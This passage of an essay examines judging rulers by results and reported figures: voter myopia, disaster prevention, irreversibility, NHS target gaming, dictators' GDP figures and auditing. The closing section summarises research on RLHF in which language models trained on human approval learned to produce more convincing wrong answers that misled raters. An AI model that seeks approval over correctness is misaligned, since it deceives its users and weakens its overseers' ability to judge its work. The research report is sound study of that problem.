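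Healy and Lenz think voters want to know total growth but rarely see a figure for it, and use recent growth instead without noticing. Patients make a similar mistake about pain. Adding milder pain to the end of a colonoscopy can make them remember the whole procedure as less painful.

Lenz also tested the idea in a poll for YouGov (2012) that asked people to rate the American economy on a four-point scale for each year of Barack Obama's term, for "these days", and for the whole period since 2008. Rating the economy "these days" one point better went with rating the whole period 0.44 points better. For 2011, the figure was only 0.15. Lenz acknowledged that some people may have taken "these days" to cover much of the term, and that the poll couldn't show which opinion caused which. The experiments are better evidence because the researchers chose what people saw.

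Not everyone agrees that voters are so short-sighted. LSE's *When evaluating a president's economic performance voters look across their entire record* (2016) describes a study that reached the conclusion in its title. Even if Healy and Lenz are right, the mistake is easy to correct. When they gave people the figure for total growth, people stopped giving the last year extra weight.

The correction matters because the timing of a boom is largely luck, and because a ruler can sometimes influence it. Richard Nixon pressed the chairman of the American central bank to stimulate the economy before the 1972 election. He won easily, and high inflation followed. However, a figure for the whole term still leaves out anything that happens afterwards. It would help citizens judge year 1 fairly in year 4, but it wouldn't help them judge the drains.

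### Governments that paid early

Some governments have nevertheless asked voters to pay for benefits decades away. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension reforms in Germany, Britain, the United States and Canada over more than a century. In 1995 the chief actuary of Canada's public pension plan forecast that its fund would run out by 2015. The federal and provincial governments then agreed to raise contributions from about 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003 and invest the extra money.

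Jacobs argued that governments make such investments when they feel safe enough from voters to impose the cost, when they believe the investment will pay off, and when their institutions allow them to overcome the groups that would lose. This is awkward for the user argument, because it means rulers plan furthest ahead when they have least to fear from the people judging them. Canadians in the 1990s also had no result to judge, because the fund still had money in it. Their governments acted on an expert's forecast.

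Voters may still accept such policies if they trust the people making the promise. In survey experiments, Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that policies with distant benefits got less support largely because people doubted the benefits would arrive, not because they were impatient.

### The clean record of a careless ruler

Waiting longer before judging the ruler would solve the problem in the drains example, because the flood comes in year 12. Waiting helps much less when a ruler's carelessness only makes a rare disaster somewhat more likely.

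Suppose a careful ruler pays for enough night watchmen to keep the risk of a disastrous fire at 1 per cent a year. A careless ruler dismisses most of them and lets the risk rise to 3 per cent. The chance of a four-year term without such a fire is 0.99⁴, or 96 per cent, under the careful ruler and 0.97⁴, or 89 per cent, under the careless one. If citizens at first think their ruler is equally likely to be careful or careless, four years without a fire should raise their estimate of the chance that he is careful only from 50 to 52 per cent.

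| Years without a fire | Probability under a careful ruler | Probability under a careless ruler | Chance that the ruler is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 52% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% | 60% |
| 54 | 58% | 19% | 75% |
| 108 | 34% | 4% | 90% |

No ruler serves for 108 years. Meanwhile, the careless ruler has lower costs every year, so a citizen who judges by results will usually prefer him.

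A fire gives citizens much more information than a quiet year, but it also misleads some of them. Among 100 careful and 100 careless rulers who each serve four years, about 4 of the careful and 11 of the careless will have a fire. If citizens dismiss every ruler who has one, they remove 15 rulers, including 4 who did nothing wrong, and keep 89 careless ones. Someone with records from all 200 cities could start to see that cities with fewer watchmen have fires more often, but a citizen couldn't learn this just by living in one of them.

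### Relief and preparation

American voters seem to treat floods and storms much as the example suggests. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares how counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in those counties over the three years before each election. It separates spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. The comparison controls for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each year, and disaster damage.

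Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, and Healy and Malhotra could rule out an effect as large as that of relief.

Yet preparedness was the better investment. They estimated that $1 spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in all. These are averages, and since governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, an additional dollar might prevent less damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. Malhotra later applied the finding to the country's poor preparation for a pandemic in an article for Good Authority.

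Despite the word "myopic" in their title, Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters ignored preparedness because its benefits came late. Voters gave no more credit for projects that started and finished within a single presidential term than for others. They also rewarded relief spending over three years about as much as relief in the last year alone. They responded instead to who got the money, rewarding payments to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris.

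This is roughly how Aristotle's guest would vote. A farmer who gets a cheque for his lost crop knows exactly what he has received, but if a sound levee had saved the crop, he would see only an ordinary field. Healy and Malhotra couldn't tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending if they received it individually, because only 0.4 per cent of it went to individuals.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) reject the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021, and 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20 per cent wanted the reverse. They also told people about an imaginary governor running for re-election who had either raised spending or left it alone, and reminded them that more spending meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising spending on prevention gained the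 governor 3.3 times as much support as raising spending on relief. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, again found strong support for putting prevention first.

Support for an imaginary governor may not predict how people vote at a real election. Voters in Pernambuco said they would punish an imaginary mayor for rejected accounts, but didn't noticeably punish their own. Gilens and colleagues therefore also looked at real votes, and found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which legislatures asked voters at a general election to approve spending only on disaster prevention. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums over a similar period. Some took place soon after a disaster, when supporters may have expected to win.

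The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom find out who provided it. The survey told people what the governor had done, and a referendum describes the project on the ballot. In an ordinary election, voters may have heard about the relief trucks but not the levee. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief, a belief that gives them little reason to publicise prevention.

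If this is right, citizens judge preventive measures better when they are proposed than after they take effect, although the user argument implies the opposite. Pericles' Athenians, who weigh a plan before anyone acts on it, are a better model for judging prevention than Aristotle's guest.

Living through disasters doesn't seem to make people much more willing to prepare for them either. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino in which people with more exposure to disasters were no keener on spending on preparation. Where a disaster does change people's priorities, the change may not last. Healy and Malhotra cite polls from New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina flooded in 2005. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the levees and flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters called flood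 protection their top concern. The polls asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller, but concern very likely did fall.

### Reasons to distrust prevention

Voters who ignore or even punish spending on prevention may be acting rationally. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) describe a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. The voters in the model are fully rational and certain that their rulers spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish a ruler who spent more.

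Suppose 60 of every 100 officials are honest and 40 are corrupt. Half the cities need a flood wall, but citizens can't tell which. Honest officials build a wall only where it is needed, so 30 of them build one. All 40 corrupt officials build one, because they take a share of the money. Only 30 of the 70 officials who build walls, or 43 per cent, are therefore honest. A replacement would have a 60 per cent chance of being honest, so citizens do better to dismiss anyone who builds a wall.

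Officials can work this out too, so honest ones who want to keep their posts stop building walls, and so do corrupt ones if another term is worth more to them than the bribe. Citizens now know that half the cities lack a wall they need. But since every official behaves the same way, citizens have no reason to dismiss any of them, and an official who did build a wall would look corrupt.

The model explains why relief might be more popular, since a farmer can check whether his payment arrived. It fits the surveys less well. When Gilens and colleagues offered people reasons for preferring relief to prevention, the risk of corruption was not among the more persuasive ones. People also said they would reward the governor who spent on prevention, though nothing in the survey suggested that this governor might be stealing.

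According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short concluded from the findings that a backlash was unlikely if the spending wasn't wasteful, both parties supported it, and officials explained what it was for. The condition about waste is the only one that voters in the model can't check themselves, so they would need an engineer or auditor they trusted.

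### When the verdict comes too late

In 427 BCE the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the adult men of Mytilene, a city that had revolted against Athens, and sent a ship with the order. Thucydides writes that the Athenians regretted the decision the next day, debated it again and reversed it by a narrow margin. They sent a second ship, which was about a day and a night behind the first and arrived just as the commander was preparing to carry out the original order. According to the historian Xenophon, the Athenians also regretted executing the six generals from Arginusae, but only when it was too late to reverse the decision.

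These results came quickly and were easy to see, but citizens lost the chance to use what they learned. A guest who dislikes one dinner can ask for a better one tomorrow, and judging by results is valuable mostly because it allows this kind of correction.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that people should consider whether a choice can be undone before they make it. If someone will learn more later, a choice he can still reverse has extra value because it lets him use the new information. Economists call this option value.

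Suppose a city can fell a forest and sell the timber for 60. The standing forest is equally likely to be worth 100, because it protects the city's water supply, or nothing. Its average value is 50, so felling would be better if the city could never learn which is true. But suppose the city will know in a year, and felling a year late costs 5. A city that waits can keep the forest if it is worth 100 and otherwise get 55 for the timber. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 55 = 77.5 on average, 17.5 more than felling now.

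This holds even if the city is not afraid of risk. If the forest could grow back cheaply within a year, the city would have little reason to wait.

Citizens who judge by results will often get this wrong. A ruler who waits has no results to show after his first year. Half the time he fells the forest anyway and has lost 5 by waiting, so a rival who wanted to fell it at once appears to have been right. The citizens would have to judge his decision by what he knew when he made it, and they can't learn that from the result alone.

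Waiting can also remove options. A city that delays building a sea wall until it is sure it needs one may flood first, and flood damage can be as irreversible as felling a forest.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the extreme version of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), about disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People have learned to manage fires, floods and dangerous machines largely by trial and error, but he argued that they can't manage existential risks this way, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. He concluded that people have to foresee these dangers and act before they have any experience of them.

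Past survival is also weak evidence that such risks are small, because people can only look back on the record if the world has survived. They would find no fatal catastrophe in it whether their rulers had been careful or careless.

A city can also lose the power to act on its judgment of its rulers, even if nothing else goes wrong. In the sixth century BCE the Athenian assembly granted the politician Peisistratus a bodyguard, and he used it to seize the Acropolis and make himself tyrant. Popper's remedy for bad rulers works only while the people can still dismiss them, so a decision that might take that power away needs more caution than any they can reverse at the next election.

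### Remedies and the experts they need

When results come late, people can judge early signs of them instead of waiting. Citizens can't yet tell whether a levee will hold in a great flood, but engineers can inspect it this year for seepage and cracks. Early signs also help with rare disasters, because small fires and near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

Someone has to know that the early sign predicts the result, and even experts can be wrong about this. Doctors once gave drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In a trial of two of these drugs published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats, and doctors discovered the danger only by counting deaths. So citizens who rely on early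 signs still need somebody to check the final result years later.

Another remedy is to hold back part of an official's reward until the results are known. British regulators require large banks to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. A city could similarly pay the magistrate who built the drains a bonus in year 12, or fine the one who refused to build them.

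Fining rulers for bad results works better when the results are late than when they are rare. In the example of the fires, carelessness raises the chance of a fire during a four-year term by about 7.5 percentage points, so a fine deters a ruler only if it is more than about 13 times what he gains by being careless (1 ÷ 0.075). Few people could pay that much if the gain were substantial, and about a quarter of those who owed the fine would have been careful. After an existential disaster, nobody would be left to collect it.

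Deferred rewards also make it harder to tell what caused a result. The jury in year 12 has to decide whether the drains or a dry winter saved the city, what later magistrates did to maintain the drains, and what the first magistrate could have known. A citizen with a dry cellar needs engineers and records from the time to answer these questions.

Some governments have appointed officials to speak for people who can't yet vote. A 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, who reviews how public bodies take the long term into account and makes recommendations. The bodies have to follow the recommendations or publish their reasons for not doing so, but the commissioner can't veto a decision.

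The users in this case don't exist yet, so nobody can ask them what problems a decision causes them. The commissioner has to rely on forecasts of what will happen to them and guess what they will care about. He is in the same position as King Thamus, who judged writing on behalf of subjects who had never used it. He may be less biased than a magistrate facing an election, but he is still an expert judging for other people, and they will never be able to dismiss him.

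Small trials stay closest to the user argument because citizens judge a result they have experienced. A city that is unsure about a new grain law can apply it in one district, ask the people there how they like it, and repeal it if it fails, so that a mistake harms few citizens.

But trials don't make slow results arrive sooner, and a trial in one district is unlikely to reveal a rare disaster. Someone also has to judge beforehand whether the trial can be reversed. In 1935 Australian sugar researchers imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles damaging the crop. The toads bred and spread across much of northern Australia but failed to control the beetles. Farmers could see that the introduction had failed, but they couldn't reverse it.

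Aristotle had a further objection to experimenting with laws. In Book II of the *Politics*, he says that changing a law is different from changing a practice in a craft such as medicine. People obey laws out of habit, which takes a long time to form, so a city that changes its laws readily weakens all of them. People may also behave differently under a law because they know it is temporary. Before a city draws conclusions from a one-year trial of a limit on the price of bread, someone who understands the bakers has to judge whether they would behave the same way under a permanent limit.

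## Results reported by the people being judged

A guest can taste the soup for himself, whatever the cook says about it. But citizens learn many of a ruler's results only through figures, which the ruler's own staff often produce. An Athenian could learn the price of bread by buying some, but he had to trust the officials who stored the city's grain to tell him how much there was.

Such figures are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the results people care about. A ruler can lie about a proxy, or report it truthfully and neglect everything it leaves out. Neglect is harder to prevent, because checking the accounts will not reveal it.

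### The price of bread and the weight of the loaf

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this neglect with a mathematical model of a worker who has several tasks. They begin with an American dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would teach whatever the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and written and spoken expression. One teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the test answers.

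In the main version of the model, an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task the worker spends it on. He is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and up to that amount he doesn't mind how he divides it between tasks.

Suppose a corn commissioner willingly works 8 hours a day, which he can spend holding bakers to a fair price or weighing their loaves. Buyers need both, since a fair price doesn't help them if the loaf is underweight. Suppose also that the value of his day is the number of hours he spends on prices multiplied by the number he spends on weights. If the city pays him a fixed wage and asks him to divide his time equally, the value is 4 × 4 = 16.

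Suppose the city, which has figures for prices but not for weights, offers him a reward for low prices. Each hour he moves from weights to prices earns him something and tires him no more, so he moves all of them. He may even work two hours longer. The value of his day is then 10 × 0 = 0, although the price figures are better than ever. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when an essential task can't be measured, a fixed wage is better than any reward for the measurable one.

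This result is extreme because the reward leaves the commissioner no reason to weigh any loaves. In a more general version, the worker may keep doing some of the unmeasured task. If the measured task can be measured perfectly, the best reward for an extra hour on it is the value of that hour minus the value of the other work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour on prices is worth 10 to buyers and displaces half an hour of weighing, which is worth 12 an hour. The reward should be 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4. If it displaces a full hour, the reward should be 10 − 12 = −2, so the city should discourage extra work on prices. But if visiting bakeries to check prices also makes it easier to weigh loaves, the reward should be more than 10.

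Dismissing rulers over a bad figure is a reward scheme of this kind. Whether it does more good than harm depends partly on what rulers would do without it. In Ferejohn's model of elections, a ruler who faces no threat does no work, so voters lose little by judging him on the few things they can measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker does some useful work even without a reward, so a badly chosen reward can make him less useful than no reward would.

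They also suggest dividing the work differently. One commissioner could be responsible for prices and be rewarded for keeping them low, while another checked weights for a fixed wage. This is harder at the top of a government, where someone has to answer for both.

Citizens can cause the same problem without using official figures. If passengers judge a bus company only by what they notice, it has a reason to spend its money on punctuality and neglect the brakes.

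### Stars for hospitals

English hospitals began to work under such a scheme in 2001. Every year the government rated each trust, an organisation that provides services within the National Health Service, from zero to three stars. The last ratings came out in July 2005, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a longer article on the ratings, calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet production plans. Each rating combined about 50 targets, a few of which counted most, and managers whose trusts did badly were more likely to lose their jobs.

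Reported results improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, but by spring 2004, 5.3 per cent did. Before the ratings, some ambulance trusts reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. After the government made 75 per cent a key target, even the worst trust managed nearly 70 per cent within a year.

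Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, unlike England, had no star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission to hospital, compared with 10 per cent of those on lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

In 2004/05 the official figures showed 96 per cent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had. Some patients may have misjudged the time, but anyone with a watch can tell roughly how long they have waited. Two years earlier, 69 per cent had reported a visit of less than four hours, so waits probably did get shorter, though by less than the official figures suggest.

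Bevan and Hood collected evidence of how trusts met their targets. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until they could be sure of seeing them within four hours. To meet the target of giving patients a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

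A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital didn't need to falsify anything because it could move effort from unmeasured patients to measured ones, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

Users sometimes noticed the problem before the government did. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and many local health authorities met it by refusing to book appointments further ahead. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter complained about this to Prime Minister Tony Blair, who was apparently surprised. She didn't need any expertise to know that she couldn't book an appointment for the following week.

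The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in between 7 and 33 per cent of the organisations examined. They think targets may also have made honest managers less honest. One London hospital twice reported failures in its own transplant programme and chose to suspend it. If managers at such a hospital see others gain stars by manipulating their figures, they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage is effective because people work willingly, and a few years of targets may therefore destroy that willingness.

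Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine. Much of the data came from the trusts whose ratings depended on it, and nobody audited it systematically. The government's reputation depended on the same figures, which gave it a reason not to check them closely. Soviet officials who supervised factories also needed the factories to meet their plans, so they tolerated cheating and sometimes encouraged it.

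### Growth seen from space

Governments have the same conflict of interest when they report economic growth, and a dictator has fewer critics who can check his numbers. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) looks for exaggeration by comparing official figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Places usually get brighter as they get richer, and a government can't easily alter what a satellite records.

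He asked whether the same increase in light came with a larger increase in reported output under autocrats than in democracies, without assuming that light measures output exactly. For example, if light grows by 10 per cent in both a democracy and an autocracy, the democracy might report output growth of 3 per cent and the autocracy 4 per cent. One such pair would prove little, since countries differ in many ways, but a gap across many countries needs an explanation.

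The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* summarises results for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Autocracies overstated yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent appeared as 2.7 per cent in official figures. At those rates, an economy that grew by 49 per cent over twenty years would appear to have grown by 70 per cent.

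An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), gives reasons to suspect deliberate exaggeration. The gap was larger in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that received a certain kind of foreign aid, it appeared only after they became too rich to qualify and no longer gained by looking poor. It also appeared in investment and government spending but not in exports and imports, which trading partners record too. Autocrats seem to avoid exaggerating what others can check, as Martinez says in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*.

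The size of the exaggeration is less certain. The draft, which covered 179 countries up to 2008, estimated that the most authoritarian governments inflated growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, less than the published figure. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson warn that most of the satellites were not designed for economists and their data can mislead, especially in comparisons over time and in small or rural areas. Martinez used an older series of light data, and *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* describes a newer one as better.

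A more basic objection is that light and output may be related differently in autocracies even if nobody lies. Growth from electrifying villages, for example, will produce more light than growth from banking. Martinez found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of statistical offices didn't explain the gap. But he can't test every difference, and his method assumes that none of the untested ones varies systematically with how democratic a country is.

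*Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) recommends calibrating the relationship between a proxy and what it measures separately for each country or context when that relationship varies. This is sensible for estimating output, but it doesn't help detect false figures, because calibrating light against a dictator's own figures would build his exaggeration into the estimates.

Researchers face a similar difficulty when they check local officials. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) used the national relationship between light and output to predict the output of prefectures. Official local figures exceeded the predictions by about 2.3 percentage points on average between 2011 and 2019. But the predictions relied on national statistics, and if these were also too high, the local exaggeration was even larger.

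*Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* found that democratic governments also overstated growth, and that an overstatement of about 1 per cent preceded a rise of about 0.5 per cent in the share of voters who intended to support the government. Since Martinez used democracies as his standard of honesty, his 35 per cent may measure only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do.

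A citizen can't correct these figures from his own experience. He knows whether his wages have risen, but the country can have a good year while he has a poor one. He has to rely on statisticians, who may depend on the ruler. After the Soviet census of 1937 produced unwelcome results, the government executed the officials in charge of it.

### Wages and gravel

If rulers can't be trusted to report their own results, someone else has to check them. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, reports an experiment that compared checks by auditors with checks by users in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money.

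Before construction began, he told officials in some randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent. In a separate part of the experiment, he had hundreds of villagers invited to the public meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. In some of these villages, people also received anonymous comment forms.

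To find out how much money had disappeared, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the roads contained. Olken's team also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team then compared the likely cost of each road with what officials claimed to have spent.

When an audit was certain, missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 per cent of the total. Inviting more villagers to meetings had little effect on average. It reduced the theft of wages but not of materials, which made up most of the cost.

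This is close to what one would expect, given what users can and can't perceive. A labourer knows whether he received his pay, and he has a personal reason to complain if he didn't. But he can walk on the road every day without learning how much gravel is under it. Even if he suspects a theft, the whole village would share the benefit of exposing it, while he would have to face the angry official himself.

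The comment forms worked better when schools distributed them than when village officials did, presumably because officials could choose whom to ask. The audits also led officials to give more project jobs to their relatives, which may have replaced some of the benefit they had previously taken as cash.

In a later study of the same roads, Olken found that villagers who suspected corruption were right slightly more often than chance. Officials had hidden much of the theft by inflating quantities of materials, which villagers found harder to check than prices. A ruler who knows what users have trouble detecting can therefore hide theft from them.

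### Report cards for clinics

Users did much better in a Ugandan experiment that Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported in *Power to the People* (2009). The researchers randomly assigned half of 50 rural clinics to a community monitoring programme. Local organisations gave villagers a report card on their clinic that compared it with others, then held meetings where villagers and staff agreed on improvements and how to check them.

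A year later, the death rate among children under five was 33 per cent lower around these clinics than around the rest. Villagers made about 20 per cent more outpatient visits, and staff were absent less often. These are very large effects for a programme that gave the clinics no extra money or drugs.

Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a similar programme at 376 Ugandan health centres. They found modest improvements in the quality of treatment and in patients' satisfaction, but no effect on how often people used the centres or on child deaths.

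The later result is better evidence about what such programmes usually achieve, because the trial was more than seven times as large. Child deaths are rare enough that a few more or fewer near 25 clinics could change the estimate considerably. But child mortality in Uganda also fell sharply in the decade between the trials, so more conscientious nurses may have had fewer deaths to prevent. If clinics were worse during the first trial, complaints could also have led to more improvement.

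The report cards also matter to the user argument because researchers compiled them from household surveys and clinic records, rather than villagers writing them from experience. A patient who finds the nurse missing on Tuesday can't tell from this whether she is absent more often than nurses elsewhere. In a second Ugandan experiment, Svensson and two colleagues held the meetings without the report cards and found little or no improvement. Villagers without the information tended to ask for things the staff couldn't provide, such as more funding, while those with it concentrated on problems that they or the staff could fix.

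The Indonesian and Ugandan results are less contradictory than they look, because Indonesian villagers had to detect stolen gravel, while Ugandan patients mostly had to press staff about absences and poor service they could see. But the larger Ugandan trial suggests that even users who know what is wrong often can't make officials do much about it.

### Auditors whom the factories paid

An auditor can have reasons to ignore problems, so the Indonesian experiment doesn't show that auditors are always better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the customer.

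Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

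Under the old arrangement, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some firms audited factories under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the factory wasn't paying them. Their honesty evidently depended partly on who hired them.

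The factories also cut their pollution modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they found it cheaper to clean up than to face the regulator with an accurate reading. The researchers changed the auditors' appointment, pay and supervision together, so they couldn't say exactly how much each change contributed.

People who live near a factory can smell some of its smoke, but they can't measure fine particles or tell which of several chimneys produced them. Here the users needed auditors, and the auditors needed the engineers who repeated their measurements.

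### Who audits the auditors

Someone also has to judge the engineers. In the *Republic*, Glaucon calls it ridiculous that a guardian should need a guardian. He is talking about drunkenness, but the same difficulty arises with dishonesty. If nobody can trust an official without an auditor, it isn't clear why anyone should trust the auditor without a second auditor, and so on.

Random checks reduce the number of inspectors this regress requires. Suppose a city has 100 auditors, and each higher level of inspectors repeats one in five of the measurements made by the level below. The city needs 20 inspectors to check the auditors, 4 to check those inspectors and 1 at the top, or 125 people in all. If an auditor gains 10 from a false report, a fine of more than 50 makes lying unprofitable, because he has a one in five chance of paying it. But nobody checks the person at the top, and if he takes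 bribes, the levels below him may learn that they can lie without being punished.

It also helps if officials can't predict the check. Bevan and Hood suggest telling managers in advance roughly how the government will assess them, but giving the exact details only afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. They also recommend random visits to hospitals, partly because staff often tell inspectors what the figures hide. Brazil chose which municipalities to audit by lottery, which made it hard for mayors to know when auditors would come.

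A record can be checked without another level of inspectors if someone with different interests keeps a second one. This may be why Martinez found no exaggeration in trade figures. Patients' memories served the same purpose in England, although the people who collected the surveys still had to report the results honestly.

Auditors are also easier to trust if others can repeat their work. A second engineer can dig another hole in the road, and someone like Aristotle's educated judge can examine the method without being an engineer. An auditor who reports only that he inspected the books and found them satisfactory gives others much less to check.

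Athens dealt with part of the regress by rotation. It chose its auditors by lot, so an outgoing magistrate couldn't pick a friend to examine him. The auditors also held an office, so when their year ended they presumably had to give an account to their successors, who would soon have to do the same.

The chain of accountability ended with the jury. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, an old juror boasts that he and his colleagues answer to nobody, a privilege that no magistrate has. Jurors were hard to bribe because there were many of them and they were assigned to courts by lot on the day. They bought the same bread and walked on the same roads as everyone else, so a magistrate could not easily deceive them about the price of a loaf. But they had to rely on the auditors' word about the gravel under the road.

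## Judging AI systems by their outputs

Aristotle complained that audiences make musicians what they are. Companies that build AI chatbots use this effect deliberately. They ask people to judge a chatbot's answers, then use those judgments to change its future answers. An Athenian jury could fine a dishonest magistrate, but it couldn't modify him to make him more likely to please the next jury.

### How ratings become training

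Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on a very large amount of existing writing. Many developers then train the model on human ratings, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually has three steps.

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a second program, called a reward model, to these choices. It gives any answer a score that predicts how much people would like it.
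3. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers use a reward model because training needs far more ratings than people could give. In the usual formula, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

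If the scores are equal, the chance that a person chooses A is 50 per cent. If 73 per cent of people choose A, its score should be about 1 point higher, whether or not A is true.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things: whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried person approves of it, and how highly the reward model scores it. Developers usually want correct answers, but the training optimizes only the score.

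Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and raters approve 80 per cent of its correct answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. They then approve 60 per cent of its answers overall. If the model learns to answer another tenth of the questions correctly, approval rises to 64 per cent. If it gets no more answers right but its mistakes become more convincing, so that raters approve 60 per cent of them, approval rises to 70 per cent. Training on approval may therefore produce more convincing mistakes instead of more correct answers.

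Judging an AI system by what it produces is a form of outcome-based oversight. Process-based oversight means judging the steps the system takes, as a teacher does when marking each line of working in a sum rather than only the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that a reward model trained on people's marks for each step was better at picking out correct solutions to maths problems than one trained only on final answers.

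Outcome-based oversight lets a system use methods that nobody had thought of, including ones that nobody would have allowed. Process-based oversight can catch a right answer reached by bad reasoning, but the overseer has to be able to follow the reasoning, so it suits Aristotle's educated judge of medicine better than his diner.

### Raters who became worse at judging

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. They used two small language models. One answered questions about passages several thousand words long, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve set problems.

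For the questions, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they imitated their raters, who tended to try a program on two or three simple cases, by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests.

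The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether the work came from the model before or after training. They earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after training |
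|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the models' answers than before, although the answers were hardly more correct. In one case, the raters did worse than chance.

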